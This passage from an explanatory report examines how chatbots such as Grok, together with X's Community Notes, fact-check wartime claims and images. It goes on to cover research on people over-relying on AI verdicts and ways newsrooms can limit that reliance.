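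Israel released a recording of what it said were two Hamas members discussing the failed rocket. Two Arabic-speaking journalists told Britain's Channel 4 News that the language sounded false, and Earshot alleged that the recording had been digitally manipulated. Outsiders could not confirm or dismiss it without the original intercept and its history. Government agencies may have good reasons for secrecy, but an outlet that reports their claims based on secret evidence should make clear that it is asking readers to trust the agency.

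Before publishing an attribution, a newsroom can set aside each piece of evidence in turn and see what remains. AP did this in November, when it lost the clip and was left with the crater, the fireball and the launches. Had it done so in October, it might have given the clip less room, whether or not it decided to wait. The former officials' letter does badly on this test, because without the press reports that its signatories could not vouch for, it contains only a motive, a known method and their experience.

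The narrow claims lasted best. The *Times* wrote that its finding about the missile did not establish what had hit the hospital, and nothing published since has forced it to retract that statement. On the day of the explosion, the advocacy group Physicians for Human Rights called for the protection of civilians and an independent investigation without blaming anyone.

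## Asking a chatbot or a crowd to check a claim

Readers who doubt a post rarely have the time or skill to geolocate it. On X, they can type "@grok is this true?" under the post, and the platform's chatbot answers most of these requests, usually in about a minute. They can also wait for other users to add a Community Note. Notes are slow and rare, but they appear only after gaining support from people who usually disagree with one another.

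### How a chatbot arrives at a verdict

A chatbot that can search the web usually works in four steps:

1. The service combines the user's question with the post, any pictures it can read and the company's standing instructions, known as the system prompt.
2. The model writes search queries, and a search tool returns web pages or posts.
3. The model composes a reply a few letters or a word at a time, choosing what is likely to come next given all this material and the patterns it learned in training.
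4. The service shows the reply, sometimes with links.

These steps don't require the model to compare a picture with its supposed original, or to write more cautiously when the search has found little. Adam Berry, an AI expert at the University of Technology Sydney, said in Dirga's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (2025) that Grok understands what a fact-check looks like but may not be carrying one out.

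Early in a crisis, when there is little to find, a chatbot's search may return accurate pages that have no bearing on the question. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, X users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Grok several times called the video real, relying on reports from CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN. Those reports were factual accounts of the war, but they would have existed whether the clip was real or fake, so they were almost no evidence either way. A search can also return a false page, such as the fake news site that misnamed the Bondi Beach bystander, or an old page about a similar event, which may be how the school in Minab was misidentified as one in Peshawar.

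beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) summarises NewsGuard audits that tested chatbots on controversial news topics. In August 2024 the chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of cases and declined to answer in 31%. A year later, with access to the live web, they repeated false claims in 35% of cases and never declined, so users no longer got the replies that would have told them to wait. If the chatbots debunked the claim in all other cases, debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%.

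Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Extra reasoning and web search helped little, but when the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best set-up reached an F1 score of 0.90, up from 0.27. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or mislabels them.) With the summaries, the models were largely looking up verdicts that people had already reached, and such verdicts usually don't exist in the first hours of an event.

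### What people ask Grok, and what it answers

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, studied what happens when X users ask Grok to check a claim. They took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained phrases such as "is this true" or "factcheck this", which yielded 47,899 queries. After excluding queries about posts that had disappeared or were themselves replies, they had 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds.

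A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted Grok's replies into verdicts, and two people checked a sample of the results. Among all posts with an answer, 20.0% got a mixed verdict and in 2.1% Grok declined to judge. Grok rated 51.4% of the 19,042 posts that got a true or false verdict as true, so people who doubted a post seem to have been about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something false. Professional fact-checkers mostly publish on falsehoods, and only 8% of a collection of more than 115,000 verdicts from 39 organisations were "true".

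Grok's verdict is not ground truth, though. Wack and Warren had a second model, from the company Perplexity, judge 600 of the cases. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Both models search much of the same web, so they may share mistakes, and the estimate of how many doubted posts are accurate depends on what kind of mistakes Grok makes. Let *t* be the real share of true posts, *a* the share of true posts that Grok calls false, and *b* the share of false posts that it calls true. Then

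observed share = *t*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *t*)*b*

If Grok misjudges 20% of true posts and 20% of false ones, the errors nearly cancel out, and the 51.4% of posts it rated true means that about 52% were true. If it calls 10% of true posts false but 30% of false posts true, only about 36% were true. So the even split is reliable only if Grok doesn't lean towards rating posts true.

Of the replies, 30.4% linked to or named a source that readers could check, 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave only a verdict.

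Of the answered queries, 89.8% were about whether a stated claim was true, and 5% were about whether a picture, video or recording was authentic. The 5% figure may understate the demand for picture checks, because the search phrases did not include "is this real" or "is this AI". Still, much of what people ask Grok is closer to looking something up than to forensics, and a model with web access should do best at that kind of task.

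Renault, Mosleh and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts and compared their ratings with Grok's. In the latest version of their figures, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. That gap is too small to be meaningful with 188 posts, so on this measure Grok-3 did about as well as another professional would have.

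A chatbot could agree with fact-checkers as often as they agree with each other and still make different kinds of mistakes. Fact-checkers may disagree mainly about borderline posts, which one might call "misleading" and another "partly true", while a chatbot might place a photograph in the wrong country. An earlier version of the paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, found that Grok and Perplexity's bot on X agreed with each other in only 52.6% of cases, so a reader's answer often depended on which one they tagged. Grok-3 is also an old model now.

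*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined who sees the chatbot's answers, using 169,137 prompts and replies from March to May 2025, just after Grok became available in X's threads. About 17.8% of the prompts asked for verification. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply, but users asked for verification a median of 6.03 hours after the post appeared. Almost all of the delay came from users, who did not see or doubt the post until much of its audience had gone. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, so even an accurate reply typically reached few of the people who had seen the post.

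### The photographs from Gaza

A wrong reply can spread much further when it is useful to someone. On 26 July 2025 Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a distraught girl begging for food in a crowd in Gaza City, and newspapers around the world put the picture on their front pages. When asked about it on X, Grok misidentified her as a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014. One answer, quoted by DW, gave the date as 10 August. Another, in Dirga's article, gave 11 August and credited Rodi Said, a Reuters photographer.

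Said had photographed Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of similar age and features, but Dirga found no matching picture among them. DW's reverse image search led to the Associated Press, which had 11 photographs of the scene, including one of the same girl from another angle. This took a checker only a few minutes, and anyone can check the result without trusting DW by looking at the second photograph.

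After other users objected, Grok correctly credited Hana at 2:59 a.m. on 28 July. At 9:18 a.m. the next day, it again identified the girl as a Yazidi in Iraq. Louis de Diesbach, who researches the ethics of technology, told AFP that telling a chatbot it is wrong changes neither its training data nor the tuning that shapes its answers, so it may well repeat the mistake.

Grok made similar errors about other genuine news photographs that summer. Senator Bernie Sanders posted a photograph of Yazan, a malnourished two-year-old in Gaza, and Grok placed it in Yemen in 2016. It identified Mariam Dawwas, a nine-year-old whom AFP's Omar al-Qattaa photographed in Gaza City on 2 August, as a Yemeni child pictured in 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that people then accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had shared the picture, of spreading disinformation. Users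 cited Grok's answers as proof that the hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported.

Berry suspected that Grok's system prompt was part of the cause. It included the instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased" when searching on controversial topics, which could make Grok discount the news agencies that had the right answer. But Grok's instructions can't explain why Le Chat, a chatbot that the French company Mistral trains partly on AFP articles, also placed the picture of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen. More likely, both models had learned a strong association between photographs of starving children and the famous pictures from Yemen.

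### One airport video, 312 answers

DFRLab's study also examined Grok's many replies about a single video. The AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, drew more than 6.8 million views in June 2025. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. It sometimes confirmed and denied within the same minute that the airport had been destroyed. Some replies placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some quoted words that did not appear in the video.

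Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. The note first appears in a screenshot from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some of its replies still called the footage real. The replies that cited the note repeated a judgment made by volunteers, so a reader who saw both the note and one of those replies had only one piece of evidence.

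Asking the same question several times can expose this kind of instability. If each reply had a 31% chance of confirming the video, independent of the others, three replies would contradict one another about 64% of the time (1 − 0.31³ − 0.69³). Contradictory replies are a good reason to ignore the chatbot, but consistent replies prove little because a model can make the same mistake every time, as Grok mostly did with the Yazidi girl.

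Notes can also depend on Grok. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that 2.6% of a sample of notes that people wrote on X in the winter of 2025–26 cited Grok as a source. A Grok answer can therefore become the source for a note, which Grok may then cite.

### Full Fact's trial

In February 2026 Full Fact began putting the claims it was checking to several chatbots just before it published its own articles. Reporters wrote a neutral question of the kind a reader might ask and sent it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before the article appeared and six after. Several chatbots sometimes made the same error, so the entries for each model add up to more than that:

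| Model | Errors before publication that involved it | Errors after publication that involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

Full Fact did not give the total number of questions, so these counts can't be turned into error rates, but 27 of the 33 earlier errors concerned a picture or video. Grok and ChatGPT said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window real. Chatbots also called real footage fake, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro said that footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) reports that Google's AI Mode authenticated a picture of a Philippine politician that had been made with Google's own image generator.

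Chatbots often corrected their answers after a fact-check was published. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture or a miscaptioned Green Party video later got it right. Grok had called an AI image of burning Jewish charity ambulances real, and a Gemini model had repeated a false story that the British commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both later gave correct answers that referred to Full Fact's articles. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission real, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok also no longer accepted an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

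OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface, which differs from the ChatGPT that consumers use. It also said that using links to social media posts in prompts, instead of the picture or video itself, affected the results. This is a serious point, since if a model can't open the link, its answer can only be a guess based on the caption. But many people do paste links, and a model could respond that it can't see the picture.

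Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that most people don't use AI through the developer channel. When it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact-checks of the claims were already online, so the result doesn't show how the chatbot would have performed in the first hours. X did not comment.

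### Tests of newer models

Chatbots did better in a test from July 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left falsehoods unchallenged less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above ordinary search results did worse than the chatbots.

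In comparing chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot as failing only if its answer did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine only if every relevant result on its first page repeated the falsehood. The choice of stories probably raised the chatbots' scores, because NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of all 15 and some were months old. All 15 were also false, so a chatbot that called everything propaganda would have scored 100%, and the test did not measure how often chatbots reject true stories.

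Morgan Wack, co-author of the study of Grok queries, told NPR that chatbots are wrong more often when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. In the test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful answers did. Caveats didn't always help, as when Meta AI repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, which a fake video had attributed to the magazine *Le Point*, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

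Chatbots can get even questions with an official answer wrong when the answer changes. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports a study of seven chatbots in October 2026, weeks before the US elections. Of their answers about how and when to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. In a British test, reported in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers were accurate, but the models sometimes presented old information as current. Neither test covered breaking news, where the facts change by the hour.

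### How Community Notes chooses a note

Any eligible X user can write a note on a post, and other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X does not simply count the votes, because a large group with one political view could then push through whatever it liked. Its main scoring program predicts each rating from four quantities:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

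Here μ is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* tends to be. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is large when the rater and note *n* share a viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the support for the note that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains. A note generally needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 to appear under a post.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains why good notes wait so long. The program pulls *i*ₙ towards zero, as if every note began with about nine ratings of no help at all. If a note's ratings average *r* above what the program expects of those raters, and *k* people have rated it, then

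*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

A note with an *r* of 0.6 therefore needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an *r* of 0.5 needs 36. Early in a crisis, few people have rated anything, so even a note that nearly everyone likes has to wait for more ratings, and many never get enough. Laprevotte found 152,749 older notes whose ratings were good enough but too few, and 44% of those received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

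X publishes about 9% of proposed Community Notes. In Wack and Warren's sample of posts that users had asked Grok about, 84.4% had no note, proposed or displayed, and 3.3% had a displayed note. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first Grok query, and only 55 of the 968 displayed notes appeared before anyone asked Grok. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 21 hours between a post and its first helpful note.

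### Why a note can't confirm that a post is true

Contributors must label each note as saying that the post is either potentially misleading or not misleading. Only notes with the first label can appear under a post. X stopped giving a status to notes with the second label in March 2022, after raters often marked them as unnecessary. It later resumed scoring them, but they still can't earn the "Helpful" status that a note needs for display. Wack and Warren found this restriction in the published code, where both rules that promote notes skip any that confirm a post. According to its documentation, X plans to change this.

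Contributors still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample, or 27.3% of all the notes. Raters marked them helpful more often than notes that flagged a post (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), but other users never saw them.

In a war, this rule makes it hard to correct false claims that a real image is fake. If replies to a genuine photograph of fresh graves call it AI-generated, a contributor can't add a visible note under the photograph saying it is real. They can only attach a note to each post that makes the false accusation, and notes rarely appear on replies. Of the 5,384 replies in the sample that users had asked Grok about, only one had a displayed note. Grok can at least answer "true", and does so about half the time.

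### Notes written by AI

Since 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which people rate like any others. Li and Bakker built one such system and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. The system dropped 29.0% of the posts it received because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and 6.9% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

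On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, which averaged 0.79. According to the researchers' equation, the advantage was about as large for a rater well to the left (a viewpoint score of −0.5) but almost zero for one equally far to the right. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes also had a slightly higher helpfulness score, 0.21 against 0.18.

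A smaller share of AI notes than human notes reached the public, however (13.07% against 18.02%). X gives a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. AI writers could work at any hour, but they had to wait for users to flag posts and then to rate the notes.

Ratings measure how helpful readers find a note, which is not quite the same as its accuracy. Raters praised the AI notes for their sources and neutral language, yet tagged them as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% against 22.6% of critical ratings, a difference that could be chance). They were much more likely to call an AI note unnecessary than a human one, often because the system had corrected a joke. The system had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and it could not run a reverse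 image search or check for a SynthID watermark, which are the tools that matter for a fake war picture.

AI now writes many of the notes on X. Indicator found that AI writers' share of helpful notes rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January, and by May it was reporting that eight bots wrote half of all notes. It also describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Other changes on X may have contributed. But if people stop rating notes because Grok has already answered them, writing notes faster won't help, since the shortage is of raters.

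### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes to ease that shortage by changing the test for publishing a note. The rule summarises a note's ratings in eight numbers, which cover how much support and opposition it has on each side of the political divide, how many people on each side rated it, and how many of those hold strong views. X would publish a note if it did at least as well on all eight as five notes that X had already published, and if no rejected note did at least as well as it on all eight. The note would also have to still pass if one more person rated it as harshly as possible. The rule does not require as many ratings as the present formula does.

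Laprevotte replayed 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 through the rule. The rule would have published 75.4% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 that X had not. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, which gives a less partisan measure of quality. Those users found the extra notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X had published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes.

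The gain in speed is modest for breaking news. On notes that both systems published, the new rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster, which would shorten delays of 7 or 21 hours only slightly. The mean gain was 9.3 hours because some of X's notes are extremely late. The extra coverage matters more than the speed, although the replay can't show how people would have rated notes that appeared earlier.

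If X ran the rule alongside its present one, a single established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%. But five accounts working together could force through 17.7% of their chosen notes, up from 4.0%. In a war, a few partisans could more easily attach a "this is fake" note to genuine footage of an atrocity, and no note saying otherwise could appear beside it.

### When a fast answer is good enough

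Whether to act on a quick verdict depends on how often it is right and on what a mistake costs. Suppose that acting on a correct verdict gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses *c* units. Acting pays on average only if the probability *p* that the verdict is right satisfies

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

At the 75% success rate in NPR's test, acting on a verdict is worthwhile if a mistake would do less than three times as much harm as a correct verdict would do good. That is true of many ordinary uses, such as deciding whether to forward a strange story to friends, where wrongly holding it back does little harm. If the harm would be 100 times the benefit, as it might be when naming a suspect or dismissing an evacuation warning, the verdict has to be right more than 99% of the time, and no chatbot in these tests came close to that.

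The 75% is an average, and a user can often tell whether a chatbot is likely to do better or worse than that on a particular question. Chatbots do best with claims that someone has already investigated. They can find an old hoax that has come back, or a debunk in a language the reader doesn't know. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised the only debunking of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. ASL19 publishes the Persian fact-checking site Factnameh. Its *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 Iran war Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly by citing fact-checkers, including Factnameh. For the 84% of questioned posts that never got a note, such an answer may be the only correction a reader sees.

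Chatbots do worst with a new picture, a disputed place or an unnamed culprit, especially when the search has found nothing about that exact file. It helps to open the links. If one leads to a page about the same picture, with the original photograph or a named person who checked it, the reader can rely on that page instead of the chatbot. If the reply cites only "reports", or true news about the wider event, it should barely change how likely the reader thinks the claim is.

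Caulfield also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better. In the first hours, the better answer may be that nobody knows yet, and chatbots can give that answer. During the 2025 war, more than four million people saw a post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. The post had begun as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab read over 170 of Grok's replies about the claim and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify it.

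## How people act on an AI verdict

A wrong answer from a detector or a chatbot does little harm if the person reading it notices the mistake. Accepting the wrong answer is over-reliance, a form of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People may overlook signs of an error or assume that the system judges better than they do.

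Some reliance on AI is reasonable, because checking every answer from a very accurate tool from scratch wastes time, and people who distrust all its answers will reject correct ones too. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* describes experiments in which people tried to spot news written by GPT-2, an old language model. They relied more on ChatGPT's advice than on other people's, and improved mainly when the advice they followed was good.

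Reliance on a tool is reasonable when people accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting answers as often as the tool is right isn't enough. If a tool is right 70% of the time and someone accepts 70% of its answers at random, that person judges only 58% of them correctly on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

### What an explanation does to error-checking

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 Americans to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and the researchers made 30% of them wrong. To help them check, a third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that a keyword-matching program ranked as most relevant, and a third read a language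 model's explanation.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

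The last two rows follow from the published averages. Accuracy counts the correct answers that people accepted plus the wrong ones they rejected, while acceptance counts the correct and the wrong answers they accepted. With 30% of the answers wrong, the share of errors that people caught is therefore

*c* = ½ + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

People who read an explanation missed about six in ten errors but were as confident in their judgements as everyone else. Their overall accuracy was not measurably lower, because they also accepted nearly every correct answer.

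Whether that trade is good depends on how accurate the tool is. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, those with explanations would judge more answers correctly than those with paragraphs once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and for a newsroom, accepting a fake is often worse than spending another minute on a genuine picture.

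The explanations were also less independent than they seemed. According to the instructions, "a different AI" would check each answer, but the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it was prompted to justify the answers. A chatbot similarly justifies its own answer when a user asks how it knows. For example, Grok defended its false match between the Minab school video and an attack in Peshawar by listing details that supposedly agreed.

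The participants were members of the public checking text, with nothing at stake beyond a small payment, so professionals working on pictures might do better. For simple facts, such as a location, the kind of help made no measurable difference to accuracy. Explanations did more harm when the answer was a list or a summary. Saying who caused an explosion is closer to a summary because it combines several findings.

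### Journalists with a detector

*Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024) put 24 American journalists through invented breaking-news stories in the style of a role-playing game. The journalists decided how to check a suspicious video, what to publish and when. They could also run the video through DeFake, a detector the researchers had built.

The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) reports that most journalists in the study started with their usual methods, such as calling established sources, and turned to the detector when they ran out of time or met another obstacle. They checked more thoroughly when a story had high political or social stakes. A few relied too much on the tool, especially when its result matched their first impression. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025*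 (2025) adds that this also happened when other checks had been inconclusive, which is when reporters have the least evidence to help them catch a wrong score.

An AI detector's score that matches a viewer's hunch feels like confirmation, even though both may come from the same feature of the picture. The blurred background of Netanyahu's café video, for example, could make a viewer suspicious and may also have caused the video's high score on Hive's detector.

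When an AI result contradicted their other evidence, some journalists began to doubt steps they had already taken, and even the other characters in the story. A little doubt is justified, but the odds rule limits how much. Suppose that calls to witnesses have put the odds that a video is genuine at 50 to 1. If a tool is nine times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine video, its flag lowers those odds to 50 to 9, so the video is still about 85% likely to be genuine.

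The study had 24 players and no comparison group, so it shows how over-reliance happens but can't show how often. The researchers still recommended releasing such tools more cautiously and training the people who use them.

### Wrong verdicts and unsure ones

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested how AI fact-checks affect ordinary readers. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked some whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by people, and others saw or could choose to open fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old.

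ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false and was unsure about 13. Readers who saw its checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. With human fact-checks, the gap between belief in true and false headlines widened by 18 percentage points.

The average doesn't show two harmful effects. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people's belief in the headline fell by about 13 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, although only two headlines fell into that group.

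A "cannot tell" answer is hard to make neutral, because it leaves the odds unchanged only if the tool gives it equally often for true and false items. ChatGPT gave unsure answers for 13 true headlines and two false ones, so in this set an unsure answer had a likelihood ratio of 6.5 in favour of the headline being true. A reader who knew this would have been right to believe those headlines a little more, but the readers had no way of knowing it, and the same reaction could be a mistake with a different set of headlines.

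A newer study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), found more benefit but the same danger. It tested GPT-5.1 with live web search. In two experiments with 705 Americans, people rated their trust in eight political headlines, discussed each one with the chatbot and rated it again. The chatbot gave a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, then cited sources. The researchers gave it either a left-leaning or a right-leaning persona and limited its searches to matching outlets.

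Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, even when the chatbot's political leaning differed from the reader's. But wrong and inconclusive verdicts also changed people's trust significantly. The benefit may have appeared this time because the model was better, because people could question it, or because comparing each person's two ratings makes small changes easier to detect. Asking for a second rating may also have prompted people to change the first. Better models make wrong verdicts rarer, but He and colleagues found no sign that readers had learned to ignore them.

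### Why fact-checkers want more than a score

Professionals have an extra reason to be dissatisfied with a bare verdict, because they have to show readers how they reached their own. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. The interviewees wanted explanations that someone else could replicate, and that traced the model's reasoning step by step, cited specific evidence, and stated clearly what was uncertain or missing.

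A rating of "30 percent artificial" doesn't show which part of a picture someone changed, as Columbia Journalism Review points out.

*From Trust to Truth* (Solopova, 2025) reports similar complaints from newsrooms and fact-checking groups in Germany and Ukraine. Deutsche Welle said image detectors usually gave it probabilities, but it needed concrete evidence, such as a marked region that a journalist could inspect and show to readers. It judged tools by whether they did equally well on real and fake material, and on that basis preferred TrueMedia to Hive and to tools on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The broadcaster RBB wanted a tool that gave the same answer each time it was asked the same question, which ChatGPT did not do.

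Ukraine's VoxUkraine said AI tools handled easy cases well, which took people little effort anyway, but were nearly useless on hard ones.

Solopova also asked how accurate a tool would have to be before people would try it. German fact-checkers said about 93% on average and Ukrainians said 70%, but only 13 people answered, including developers and officials.

Professionals do not always want more explanation. Detector Media, another Ukrainian group, preferred to do its own analysis. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which written explanations helped laypeople identify disinformation but did not help journalists.

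### A tool without a single verdict

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that developers at the University of Sheffield and AFP built in regular sessions with journalists and fact-checkers. The tool is part of a browser plugin with more than 140,000 users.

When someone pastes in a link, the assistant shows them the page's text, pictures and links, and compares the text and pictures with a database of known fakes. If it finds a match, it links to the original fact-check. It also warns about sites on lists of unreliable sources. For each picture it suggests suitable tools, including a magnifier, a metadata reader, a check for content credentials and an AI-image detector. After users asked for help with the results, the developers added pop-ups explaining what each classifier measures.

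The known-fakes database is least useful in the first hours of an event, when nobody has yet checked the new fakes. The domain of the site that invented "Edward Crabtree" was registered on the day of the Bondi Beach attack, so it probably wasn't on any list by that evening. Some of the assistant's text classifiers are also weak. The one that looks for persuasion techniques has an average F1 score of only about 0.24 across techniques, and an explanatory pop-up doesn't make it more accurate.

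At a fact-checkers' conference, 72 users rated their satisfaction with the assistant at 3.56 out of 5 on average. The survey did not measure whether the assistant helped them catch more errors. *FAccT-Checked* (2026) notes that journalists often prefer familiar tools such as Google when a verification tool is hard to learn or doesn't fit newsroom routines.

### Ways to limit over-reliance

Deutsche Welle wants its journalists to be able to check a file themselves before they consult an AI tool. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for keeping the person's judgement separate from the AI's. It compares two ways of working, using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten data sets, which included deepfake videos and news headlines. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, a person and the AI judge separately,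 and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten data sets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. Much of the gain came from cases where people saw correct advice and ignored it. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, they changed their minds only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker agreed with the AI 71% of the time. So people can rely too little on a tool as well as too much.

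If a person is right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the separate method is right with probability

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ha*

The final verdict is right when the person and the AI are both right, or when only one of them is right and the tiebreaker agrees with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the final verdict is right about 83% of the time. If people are right only 51% of the time, that falls to 66%, well below the AI's 80%.

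The method was about 10 points more accurate than showing people the advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. On those figures, the AI has to be right at least 53% of the time for the method to be more accurate overall. The visual detectors that Yu and colleagues tested on pictures from real events averaged 58% balanced accuracy, so the gain with them would be about one point.

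A person and an AI can also agree on a wrong verdict. In the example with 70% and 80% accuracy, they agree in 62% of cases and are both wrong in 6%, so about one agreed verdict in ten is wrong. That error rate may be good enough for sorting a queue, but not for telling the public that a picture is fake.

The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The German fact-checking organisation CORRECTIV has several people review AI findings independently, which it calls the "six-eye principle", and has asked whether AI could count as the third pair of eyes. AI would save no one any time if it could only be added as a fourth pair.

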